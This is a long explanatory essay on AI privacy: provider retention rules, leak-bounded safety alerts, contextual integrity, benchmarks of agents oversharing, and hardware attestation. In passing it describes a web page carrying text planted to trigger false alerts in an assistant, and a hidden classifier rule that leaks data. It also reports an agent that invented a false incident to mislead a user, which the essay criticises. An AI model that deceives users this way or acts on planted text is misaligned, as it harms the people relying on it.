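Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's rule has been to keep prompts and replies for 30 days when customers use its strongest models, the Mythos and Fable series, even if those customers are businesses that had zero retention for other models. By default, no employee can read the stored text. If automated software flags a conversation for potential harm, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless the software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

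Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule, but it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to the DeepLearning.AI analysis. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI models, also declined because Anthropic would have stored its private test questions.

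### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different arrangement on 19 August. Private Safety Processing works in these steps:

1. The customer's conversations stay on computers that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.
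2. Automated software reviews related conversations together.
3. If it finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account.
5. The customer investigates using its own records. To appeal, it may choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

Zero retention here means the provider keeps nothing its staff can read. Someone still has to store the text, which for the clinic could mean a copy of Ana's conversation that would not otherwise exist.

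The arrangement is a permitted disclosure, and it has the same form as the rule that lets Ben learn only which times are free. Let *h* be the conversations under review and *F*(*h*) the signal that OpenAI receives. Let meta(*h*) be what OpenAI needs to run and bill the service, such as the account, the times and the lengths. For any two sets of conversations *h* and *h′*, and everything *o* that OpenAI's staff might see,

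if meta(*h*) = meta(*h′*) and *F*(*h*) = *F*(*h′*), then Pr[staff see *o* | *h*] = Pr[staff see *o* | *h′*]

Suppose Ana could send either a message about her blood thinner or one of the same length about parking. Neither would trigger an alert, so OpenAI's staff must see the same thing whichever she sends.

The observer in this rule is OpenAI's staff. A rule that named all of OpenAI would be false, because the company's computers have to read Ana's message to answer it. The reviewing software has to read it too. According to the DeepLearning.AI analysis, neither company had explained in August how its software would unlock text that its staff could not. The clinic must therefore also assume that the software sends out only the signal.

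*F* also needs its own definition. If it means "whatever the software reports", every classifier satisfies the rule, including one that raises a low-severity fraud alert whenever a patient takes a blood thinner. The clinic could ask OpenAI to define *F* by a specific version of the classifier that an outside reviewer has examined, or by a written description of what belongs in each category. As of August, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its criteria for judging something unsafe.

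### How much the signals could carry

OpenAI's preview does not give the number of categories, so this example uses invented figures. With 15 categories and four severity levels, plus "no alert", each review has 15 × 4 + 1 = 61 possible signals. A review can leak at most log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits, by the measure in the previous section. A hundred reviews can leak at most 593 bits, enough for 74 characters of ordinary text.

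A classifier that works as intended would reveal much less. If it raised an alert in one of every 1,000 reviews, 100 reviews would reveal at most about 1.7 bits of information on average. But OpenAI could learn from a single alert that a particular company may be involved in a cyberattack.

The ceiling of 593 bits matters when the classifier doesn't work as intended. Suppose an employee adds a hidden rule that encodes text in the choice of category and severity. Six signals could carry a ten-digit insurance number, because there are about 51 billion possible sequences of six signals and only 10 billion such numbers. The customer would probably notice six baseless alerts, but it might miss a rule that raises one plausible alert when a conversation mentions a certain journalist. That alert would identify a customer who is discussing her.

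A limit on alerts sharply reduces the maximum OpenAI can learn. If it may receive at most two alerts in a hundred reviews, there are about 17.8 million possible sequences, or about 24 bits. If it receives the alerts together at the end, without their order, there are 1,891 possible combinations, or about 11 bits. But an attacker who knew the limit could set off two minor alerts and then proceed unobserved. Reserving part of the limit for the most severe alerts would help with this. Alerts held until the end may also arrive after the attack.

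#### Honest mistakes

A classifier can also leak information through ordinary errors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 reviews in 100,000 concern real misuse. The software catches nine of them and also raises a false alert on one in every 1,000 harmless reviews. OpenAI then receives about 109 alerts, of which nine are correct, and it may not be able to tell which nine from the category and severity alone.

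If a false alert threatens the clinic's account, the clinic can clear itself on appeal by showing OpenAI the conversation. OpenAI describes this as the customer's choice, but the clinic has a strong reason to share the conversation, which belongs to Ana. The specification should list appeals as a separate disclosure and state whether the clinic needs Ana's agreement or must first remove details that identify her.

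Strangers may also be able to cause alerts. If the classifier is a language model, a web page that the assistant reads could contain text written to look like an attack in progress. The page's owner would learn nothing about Ana directly, but might get the clinic's account suspended and would then see the assistant stop working.

The full alert gives the customer some protection, because the customer can compare each alert with the conversation that caused it. The customer has to keep checking after every update, since a new version of the classifier is a new *F*. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk outline by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates and appeals among the challenges of such designs.

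### Anthropic moves the storage to the customer

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a system with much the same structure. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* attributes the change to feedback from more than 100 businesses. The businesses said adding another firm that holds their data meant notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts. Some worked under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person should look at each flag, but wanted that person to be one of their own employees.

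With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep the text in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a specification has to record which ones the clinic has switched on. The table below covers the case where all three are on.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
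|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text stays | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company that offers the model | In the customer's cloud account | With the customer, or encrypted with OpenAI |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer opts to manage them | The customer | The customer |
| Who may read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
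| What the provider's staff receive | The flagged conversation | An alert | The alert's category and severity |

Anthropic's September announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer. Metz's later article, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, adds that Anthropic will also get an alert, though without access to the related text. A clinic that relied only on the announcement to specify what its provider may learn would have missed this disclosure.

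Metz also writes that the cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored text. The clinic would therefore rely on Anthropic to write software that reports only what it should, and on the cloud company to run that software unchanged.

#### How matters stand

Anthropic released an early version of the system on 23 November 2026. Customers of the Mythos and Fable models must still keep their text for 30 days, but may now do so in their own cloud accounts. Until the system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. It had already exempted the latest version of its Opus model from the 30-day requirement, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

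*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. On 25 November, OpenAI began testing a companion product, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the product runs the model inside isolated hardware that hides prompts and replies from OpenAI during processing. If that hardware does what OpenAI intends, the observer in the rule above could be OpenAI as a whole.

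Neither company's arrangement covers everyone. OpenAI's is for eligible business customers, and people with personal ChatGPT plans keep their existing settings. Anthropic already stores what people write on its consumer plans. Ana could have stronger protection when she writes to her clinic than when she asks a chatbot the same question at home.

### What the provider can no longer check

If the provider stores the text, customers have to trust it to keep their secrets, but if the customer stores it, the provider has to trust the customer to keep an honest record. Customer storage works well when a thief has stolen a bank's password, because the bank is a victim and will want to investigate. Anthropic lists stolen credentials among its main concerns.

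This arrangement works badly if the customer is the attacker, who would then receive the full alert and could delete or alter the stored conversations. The provider can still suspend the account, but it cannot read the conversations to learn how the attempt worked. This is the best argument for Anthropic's original rule. As a partial remedy, the provider could keep a short cryptographic fingerprint of each exchange, computed with a secret key. A later scan would then detect missing or altered text, and the fingerprint would reveal nothing about the words to anyone without the key.

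Attacks spread across several companies are harder to detect. Both providers want to find misuse that spans accounts, but if each company's text stays in its own storage under its own keys, software scanning one company's conversations cannot compare them with another's. The provider can compare alerts, but the part of an attack that appears in one company's conversations may not be enough to trigger one. To connect the parts, the software would have to send some description of the conversations out of each company's storage, which would be a further disclosure with its own entry in the specification.

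Gogia concludes that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer. A bank has staff for this, but a dental clinic would probably have to pay somebody to do it or leave its alerts unread.

### Disclosures that the law requires

OpenAI promises that its staff do not see customers' content, with an exception in a footnote. United States law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its software flags as possible abuse, and people review them, even for customers with zero retention.

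The exception applies whenever the software flags an image, so it also covers some harmless images. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that a classifier OpenAI introduced in November 2026 reduced the images that needed review by 48% in early internal tests, while finding about as many abusive ones as the existing system. This means at least about 48% of the images the existing system sent for review were not abusive. For example, the software could flag a medical photograph sent by a clinic that treats children. An accurate entry would therefore be "images that the software flags as possible abuse", since "abuse images" would leave out the harmless ones.

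OpenAI also warns ChatGPT users that repeated violations of its rules on such material could lead to a report to the police. A specification should distinguish reports the law requires from reports a company chooses to make, because the company can change its voluntary reporting at any time.

Courts can also compel disclosure. In 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never kept their data. A preservation order overrides the promise to delete logs. It does not itself give them to anyone, but a court can later order the company to disclose any that still exist.

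#### Writing them into the specification

The usual wording is "except where the law requires it". This is honest, since no contract can overrule a court, but it sets no limit that a reader could check. A more useful statement starts from what each party holds. If Held(*t*) is everything the provider has in readable form at time *t*, or could make readable, an order at that time to hand over existing records satisfies

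Compelled(*t*) ⊆ Held(*t*)

Suppose a provider deletes conversations after 30 days, and a court orders it to stop deleting on 1 March. The provider then has conversations from 30 January onward, and by 1 June it has four months of them. A provider with zero retention would have none from before the order. A court might conceivably order a provider to start recording. Only a design that prevents the provider from reading the text, such as the one OpenAI is testing, would leave it with nothing useful to record.

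Moving the text to the customer also moves the risk. The DeepLearning.AI analysis notes that neither company had addressed whether a lawsuit against the provider could reach logs on a customer's servers. A lawsuit against the clinic very likely could. The clinic might write these entries:

| Trigger | What comes out | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags an image as possible child abuse | The image | The provider's reviewers, then the authorities if the image appears abusive |
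| A court orders the provider to hand over records | Any alerts and account data, and any text the provider can read | The court and the parties to the case |
| A court orders the clinic to hand over records | The stored conversations and the clinic's own records about the patient | The court and the parties to the case |

Each entry should also name who tells the patient, and when. The clinic's contract should require the provider to report any order that stops deletion, as far as the law allows, because from that day the clinic can no longer guarantee the retention period it promised Ana.

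## Whether a disclosure suits its context

The clinic's specification lets the insurer, but not Ana's employer, learn that she had a tooth extracted. A label could record either choice, but the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a reason for the difference. In this theory, each social setting, such as health care, employment or friendship, has its own roles, purposes and norms about who tells what to whom. A flow of information is proper when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy, since a clinic that refused to tell the insurer anything would also break a norm.

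### Five parameters

Nissenbaum, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). One such condition is consent. Another is confidentiality, which forbids the recipient to pass the information on.

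The table shows the clinic disclosing the same extraction to three recipients.

| Parameter | Insurer | Employer | Husband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | The clinic | The clinic |
| Subject | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Recipient | The company that pays for the treatment | The company she works for | The person taking her home |
| Type of information | Her extraction | Her extraction | Her extraction |
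| Condition | In confidence, to settle her claim | The employer phoned to ask why she was away | Ana agreed that he could hear how to care for her |
| Proper? | Yes | No | Yes |

Changing one entry can change whether a disclosure is proper. The clinic may write to Ana's employer if she asks it to. If her husband phones a month later to ask what else she has had done, the clinic should not tell him without her agreement. Norms also apply to roles rather than named parties. If Ana's employer runs its own health plan, the company may receive the claim as her insurer, but its personnel department may not see it.

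A rule that considers only the type of information cannot make these distinctions. It also fails when someone can infer a sensitive fact from ordinary ones, as when a colleague sees Ana eating soup for a week. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) doubt the popular claim that AI can infer everything from everything, but they accept that its inferences weaken any law that restricts only listed categories of data.

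The theory also covers new flows. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, set out the analysis in four steps: identify the flow, identify the established norm, check whether the flow breaches it and, if it does, judge whether the flow is legitimate anyway. Before the clinic had an assistant, a patient who mentioned her medicines at the desk told only the clinic. Now an AI company also receives this information, which breaches the old norm. To judge whether the new flow is legitimate, the clinic would consider who gains and who loses, the effect on values such as fairness, and whether the change serves the purposes of health care. Patients can now get answers at night, but if some of them stopped mentioning their medicines, the dentist would treat them less safely, which would count heavily against the change.

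### Norms in temporal logic

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed part of the theory in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "since" to ordinary logic. Nissenbaum was one of the four authors. In this style, the clinic could write its norm for employers as

□ [ send(*c*, *e*, *m*) ∧ contains(*m*, *q*, *t*) ∧ clinic(*c*) ∧ employer(*e*, *q*) ∧ treatment(*t*) → (¬withdraw(*q*, *e*) S consent(*q*, *e*)) ]

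The sign □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and S means "since". Under the formula, whenever a clinic *c* sends *e*, the employer of a patient *q*, a message *m* containing information *t* about that patient's treatment, the patient must have consented to this and not withdrawn consent since. The formula contains all five parameters, with the condition after the arrow. If the condition were only that the patient had consented at some time, the clinic could keep writing to the employer after the patient withdrew consent.

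A positive norm permits disclosures, and a negative norm restricts them. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, gives examples of both from HIPAA. One clause permits a clinic to disclose health information for treatment. Another requires the patient's authorisation before anyone discloses psychotherapy notes, with some exceptions. A disclosure is acceptable if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it.

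Barth and colleagues showed that their logic could express privacy provisions from HIPAA and from American laws on children's online data and on financial records. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a set of slides about this research, describes these provisions as sample clauses. *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) extended the work to the full privacy rules of HIPAA and GLBA, the financial law.

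A norm like the clinic's is a trace property, so it allows the reply that offers Ben only nine o'clock, which leaks information without naming a treatment. The norm would prohibit that reply only if "contains" covered everything Ben could infer, and then nobody could check compliance from the message alone.

### How well AI agents follow unwritten norms

Most agents receive no such formulas and have to work out what is appropriate to disclose. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests this with AgentCIBench, a set of 117 scenarios with no attacker. Each scenario gives an agent the contents of a user's messenger, calendar, to-do list and other apps, and an everyday request, such as sending a colleague the office supplies list. Some scenarios place private items next to those the agent needs. Others have a vague request, or content that suits one recipient but not another.

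Every scenario has a list of items the agent's message must include and a list it must leave out. The agent completes the task if everything on the first list appears, and it leaks if anything on the second does. A program looks for the items, and a language model looks for paraphrases that the program missed. An agent can avoid leaks by refusing to act, so Goel and Gurevych divide the leak rate *L* by the share of scenarios the agent attempted, which is one minus the refusal rate *R*:

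*L* ÷ (1 − *R*)

They tested 15 agents. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Tasks completed | Scenarios with a leak | Refusals | Leaks among attempted scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6% | 62.4% | 22.2% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

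Twelve of the 15 leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average was 67.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most tasks and also leaked the most, so an operator cannot rely on task success to choose an agent that leaks less. All five models now have successors.

Goel and Gurevych generated the scenarios with a search that kept those in which other models completed the task and overshared, so these rates do not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. The comparison between agents is more informative than the absolute rates.

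In a smaller test, two of the agents operated the apps through the screen, as they would for a real user. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message or other output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, the user wrote that Nora had asked for a status update, and told the agent to check the to-do list and send her "the remaining". Opus sent all twelve open items, and the scoring counted four as leaks, including the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner.

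Some users would call that oversharing, while others would say the agent did what they asked. Two human annotators agreed closely with the benchmark's scoring, but their agreement is weak evidence that the lists of forbidden items match what a particular user would want. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that such judgements may vary between cultures, organisations and individuals.

When agents were instructed to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, leaks among attempted scenarios fell from 51.7% to 16.2% on average across three models, and the share of tasks completed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The models could often tell what was appropriate but did not apply that judgement unprompted.

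### Court cases and unstable judgements

*PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) uses real legal cases under several laws, so the correct answers do not depend on the researchers' own sense of propriety. Models judged legality better when given the five parameters and the applicable regulations. Asking them to reason step by step, or having them retrieve legal text, did not help consistently.

In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) tested six models, one of them in two settings, on the benchmark's 214 HIPAA cases. The most accurate, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with the courts in 87.8% of cases. But the law prohibited the disclosure in only 20 cases, and the model permitted 11 of those. A clinic that relied on the overall accuracy would miss these errors, which matter most to its patients.

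Small changes to a prompt's wording can also change a model's judgement, so Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise studies that test a single wording. A fair test varies one thing at a time. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) keeps a story about a coworker's illness fixed and changes only who asks about it: a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. If the answer changes with the recipient, the model may be following a norm. But if it also changes when "May I tell" becomes "Is it all right to tell", the clinic cannot say which norm the model follows, and Ben can keep rephrasing until he gets the answer he wants.

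### Deciding outside the model

Thornton and colleagues take the decision away from the model. In their design, an accountable person or body writes the policy, and ordinary software enforces it:

1. The assistant asks for documents, and the software finds candidates without showing it their contents.
2. For each document, the software checks whether the requester's role may receive it and whether the requester is acting in that role. A doctor doing administrative work does not count as a doctor.
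3. If the document concerns a person, the software also checks for a recorded relationship, such as being that patient's dentist.
4. The assistant receives a document only if it passes every check.

The wording of the request doesn't affect the decision, so rephrasing it cannot help Ben. The researchers tested all 2,520 combinations of 24 invented people and 105 invented clinic documents, and every decision matched the policy. This confirms that they programmed the policy correctly but, as they acknowledge, not that the policy is a good one.

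Writing the labels is tedious, so an operator might give the job to a language model, which Thornton and colleagues also tested. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of the documents, but the right list of permitted roles for 23% to 80%. Depending on the model, the labels led to 9 to 64 cases where a document was released against the policy, and 26 to 100 where it was withheld although the policy allowed access.

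The models were also inconsistent. When each labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. Taking a majority vote of the five attempts did not reliably fix this, and for one model it released more forbidden documents than any single attempt had.

Thornton and colleagues attribute the failure to information missing from the documents. A reader can tell that a record of an extraction is clinical, but not whether this clinic lets its billing staff read it. Somebody has to decide that, and a better model cannot recover a decision that is not in the text. One expert wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The models' answers also changed between identical attempts, and that result does not depend on the labels.

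The software enforces only part of the theory. The sender is always the document store, and the system records the transmission principle without checking it separately. The system could not enforce the norm about employers unless the clinic added a record of who had consented and who had withdrawn consent. It also treats each document as a unit, so a page with Ana's diagnosis and a billing code goes to the insurer whole or not at all.

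Software that checks only who may read a record would not have prevented the leaks in AgentCIBench. Those users were entitled to read everything in their own apps, but the agents passed on the wrong things. Similarly, Ana's dentist is allowed to open her record and might ask the assistant to confirm her absence to her employer. The software would let the assistant read the record but would not check the letter. The clinic would also need a check on outgoing messages, such as the readers rule for labels, and a person or model to judge free text. Goel and Gurevych tried a separate model that edited each draft without knowing the task. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but completed tasks fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the editing model also removed things the recipient needed.

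### Vaguer statements and false ones

Leaving something out can draw attention to it. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker who needs time off for a job interview and asks an AI agent to write to the manager. The agent could give no reason, give a vaguer one, or invent another, such as a training session. The paper calls the last strategy pseudonymisation.

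They compared these strategies against a baseline with no protection in 792 scenarios, using seven models. Another model played the recipient and asked two natural follow-up questions. An adversary model then read the conversation and guessed the secret, scoring 1 for an exact guess and 0.5 for the right category. The overall score is privacy (one minus the adversary's score) multiplied by how well the message served its purpose. The leakage column below averages the published results for the seven models.

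| Strategy | Leakage after follow-up (lower is better) | How natural the reply seemed, out of 5 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 4.40 | 0.694 |
| Leave it out | 0.16 | 3.64 | 0.730 |
| Give a vaguer statement | 0.24 | 3.41 | 0.664 |
| Give a different statement | 0.22 | 4.35 | 0.764 |

The invented reason has the best overall score because recipients found it satisfying, but leaving the information out leaked less with every model, even after the follow-up questions. Leakage increased least under questioning with the invented reason. Its rate of exact guesses rose by 3.9 percentage points after the follow-up, compared with 8.3 for leaving the information out and 11.8 for the vaguer statement, which tended to prompt questions.

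When an employer or landlord could discriminate based on what they learned, every strategy scored poorly, because the request itself often revealed the information. Ana's employer can tell from a note on the clinic's letterhead that she saw a dentist, whatever reason the note gives.

#### When it becomes deception

Xiao and colleagues argue that inventing a reason for a leave request is a way of managing disclosure, not deception, because users control information about themselves and the manager can still approve the leave and plan for the absence. They exclude cases where the recipient has a legitimate need for the truth, including medical care, legal proceedings and safety.

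One of their comparisons is a worker who says "I have a personal appointment" instead of mentioning therapy. That statement is true, so it supports the vaguer strategy. A worker who says "I'm at a training session" is saying something false and intends the manager to believe it, which is deception by any ordinary standard. It may be justified, as in their other comparison, where a tenant hides from a landlord that she is fleeing domestic violence. They also cite the European Union's data protection law, which recognises pseudonymisation. The law uses that term for processing data so that nobody can link it to a person without additional information, which does not involve telling the recipient anything untrue.

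Their illustration breaks the limits they set. A woman asks her partner about a colleague's disciplinary case and names the right man. The agent replies that she has mixed up the names, blames an invented colleague and describes an incident that never happened. The secret was the colleague's, not the user's, and the reply persuades her that her correct memory is wrong. The reply scored full marks in the evaluation, partly because the fabrication was undetectable.

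A vague statement can deceive too. If the employer asks whether Ana can operate machinery on Tuesday afternoon and the clinic replies that she "came in for a routine visit", the words may be defensible, but they suggest she had no sedative. A workable test is whether the reply is meant to give the recipient a false belief, and then whether the recipient will act on that belief in a way that harms someone.

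None of the five parameters records whether a statement is true, so a specification needs a separate rule about honesty. The clinic could require its assistant never to state a falsehood about a patient, and to decline openly when a true but vague answer would mislead. The assistant could tell the employer, "We only discuss patients' visits with their permission." If it gives that reply about everyone, it reveals nothing about Ana and deceives nobody.

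### Whether written norms miss the point

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that most work applying contextual integrity to language models borrows the theory's vocabulary but leaves out its substance. They reviewed nine studies and found that eight measured something else, such as whether models leak sensitive data, share as little as possible, or comply with the law. They distinguish laws from social norms, since photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Norms also differ between communities and change over time, and the theory requires judging whether a norm is legitimate, which a list of permitted information flows cannot do.

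Ganesh and colleagues add that existing tools take their fixed norms from legal codes, surveys or the designers' own opinions, so they struggle when circumstances change. Surveys collect individual preferences, which may not capture a norm that protects a whole community. They also argue that an imperfect framework is not necessarily better than none, because people who feel protected may share more than they otherwise would.

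These criticisms apply to the evidence in this section. AgentCIBench's lists contain its designers' judgements, PrivaCI-Bench tests legality, and Thornton and colleagues treat the policy as correct by definition. None of them shows that a flow is appropriate in Nissenbaum's sense.

But the criticisms do not show that writing norms down is a mistake. Nissenbaum helped to write the 2006 logic. She and Shvartzshnaider also co-wrote *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016), which turned users' expectations into rules that a computer can check. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say that the analysis starts from a snapshot of the norms at one time. A written rule can serve as that snapshot, as long as nobody treats it as the final judgement. Researchers have also begun to build formal models of how norms change. SoS-VO's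 *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* describes this work, with the example of a classroom discussion board whose rules no longer fit after online courses arrive.

The best argument for a written norm is that somebody can check it even when it is incomplete. Datta and colleagues found that parts of HIPAA depend on facts no log contains. For example, a hospital may tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime, and software cannot observe a suspicion. Their checking program marks each condition as true, false or unknown. It settles what it can from the log and returns the remaining conditions, which it checks again when more information arrives or leaves to a human auditor. They used it to check simulated logs against the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule, and designed a second program that learns from past audits how often people should examine the remaining conditions.

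Suppose the clinic's assistant emails Ana's employer to confirm her extraction. The program could confirm from the records that the recipient is her employer, that the message names a treatment, and that she consented in March and has not withdrawn her consent. If the norm also requires that the email serve the purpose she agreed to, the program would return that condition as undecided, and a member of staff would read the email to decide it.

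The program could not apply a rule such as "share only what is appropriate", so the staff would have to read every email. Ana could not object to the rule either, since she would not know what it allowed. If she thinks consent given in March should lapse by December, she can point to the condition in the written norm that she wants changed. Ganesh and colleagues' worry about false security remains, so the clinic should publish the norm with its date, its approver's name, and the conditions that only a person can check.

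The clinic is also an easier case than the general-purpose chatbots that Ganesh and colleagues mainly criticise, because it is one setting with a few known roles. They recommend building separate applications for such settings. A chatbot that helps the same person with a diagnosis, a job application and a quarrel with a neighbour would first have to recognise which setting's norms apply, and people may disagree about that as well as about the norms themselves.

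## Checking the running service by code analysis, attestation and logs

Ana can learn from a published norm what the clinic's assistant should do, but not whether the machine that answers her tonight follows it. Several links connect the norm to that machine, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the specification to the source code | A proof, an automatic check or a reviewer's reading | The specification omits something, or the check skips part of the code |
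| From the source code to the finished program | Someone else builds the same source and gets an identical file | The build tools add the same fault for everyone |
| From the finished program to the running machine | Remote attestation | Someone has broken the hardware, or its maker cheats |
| From the running machine to its past actions | A log that nobody can alter unnoticed | Some actions never reach the log, or the operator shows Ana a different log |

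Strong evidence for one link does not make up for missing evidence for another. Garby and colleagues' machine-checked proof for LLMbda covers the interpreter's code, but a provider could still run a different program.

### Secure processors and remote attestation

The administrator of an ordinary server can read its memory. A secure processor encrypts the memory of one isolated section of the machine, usually a confidential virtual machine, and blocks the rest of the machine from accessing it. Some graphics processors offer similar protection, so a large language model can run inside the isolated section. The model processes unencrypted text there, which is far faster than computing on encrypted data. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, expect practical AI services to need unencrypted text for the foreseeable future, so users have to trust the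 hardware maker.

Isolation helps Ana only if her phone can tell that it has reached such a machine. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, describes how a phone checks this before it sends messages to an AI model for a summary:

1. The phone sends a fresh random number.
2. The isolated software makes a new pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other inside.
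3. The processor signs a report. It contains a measurement, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that started, and fingerprints that cover the public key and the random number. The signing key is unique to the chip.
4. The phone checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends at AMD, the processor's maker.
5. The phone checks that the random number is its own, which rules out an old report, and that the measurement belongs to approved software.
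6. The phone opens an encrypted connection using the public key in the report, so only the isolated software can read what it sends.

If the hardware is sound, these steps prove that a genuine chip started a particular program and that the connection ends inside it. They do not prove that the program keeps secrets, since a program that posted every message on a website would also have a valid measurement.

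Attestation can also cover the model. A start-up program can compare the model's weights with fingerprints in the measured software and refuse to load weights that don't match. The hidden test tokens that Pal and colleagues propose can also detect a substituted model. The token test does not depend on a chip maker, but a provider that skipped one token of a 100-token prompt would pass it about 97% of the time.

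### Public logs of approved software

Step 5 assumes a list of approved measurements. If the provider controls the list, it can approve a special version of the program for Ana alone. A transparency log makes that hard to hide. It is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. Most such logs use a Merkle tree, in which each fingerprint covers the ones below it, so changing any old entry changes the top fingerprint.

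If phones connect only to software listed in the log, the provider can still run a harmful version but must first publish its fingerprint, which deters a provider that wants to act covertly. The log's operator could still show different readers different lists, or show an old one, so readers have to compare what they see or rely on independent witnesses.

### What Apple, Google and Meta let outsiders check

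Apple introduced *Private Cloud Compute* in 2024 as a service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promises that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, can access the personal data in a request, and that the service deletes the data after replying. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general logging. Only predefined log entries and performance measurements can leave them.

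A user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements are in the public log. Apple publishes the software behind each entry within 90 days, so outsiders may be unable to inspect a version while it is in use, but Apple cannot later deny having run it. With the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a researcher can download a release, run it in a simulated server on a Mac and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple publishes only some of the source code, so researchers mostly study compiled programs, which is slower than reading source but doesn't require trusting that the source and the program match.

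Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) makes almost the same promise, that user data is unavailable to anyone else, "including Google". Google commissioned a review from NCC Group, which spent 100 working days on it. Anderson and colleagues at the firm found strong protection against rogue employees. But if Google as a whole decided to expose user data, the only remaining protection would be the relays that make it hard to target one person by hiding users' internet addresses. A user's phone relied on an internal Google service to check the servers' attestations, and Google could make that service approve an altered server.

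Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable because Google also designs the chips. Designing the chips does give Google this power, but secretly changing a chip is much harder than having an internal service issue a false approval. If the phone checked the attestation itself, Google could deceive it only by changing a chip. In November 2025 Google published fingerprints of its programs, but only auditors it admitted to its internal systems could verify the service. It planned to let outside experts inspect attestations later.

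In Meta's system, the phone checks the attestation and another company, Cloudflare, keeps the log. Eligible researchers can examine the programs. The models and system prompts stay private, so an outsider can see that a system prompt has changed but not how. The log is a simple list without a Merkle tree, so its accuracy depends more on Cloudflare.

| | Apple | Google, November 2025 | Meta, October 2026 |
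|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the servers' attestations for the user | The user's device | An internal Google service | The user's device |
| What outsiders can inspect | Every released program and some source code | Fingerprints; more only for auditors Google admits | Programs, for eligible researchers |
| Whom the user still has to trust | The makers of the chips, originally Apple alone | Google as an organisation | AMD, Nvidia and Cloudflare |

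Attestation would not protect Ana from what the approved program is designed to send out. When Meta's service needs current information, the model writes a search query, and the program sends it in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, removes the user's identity, and lets users see the queries and turn search off.

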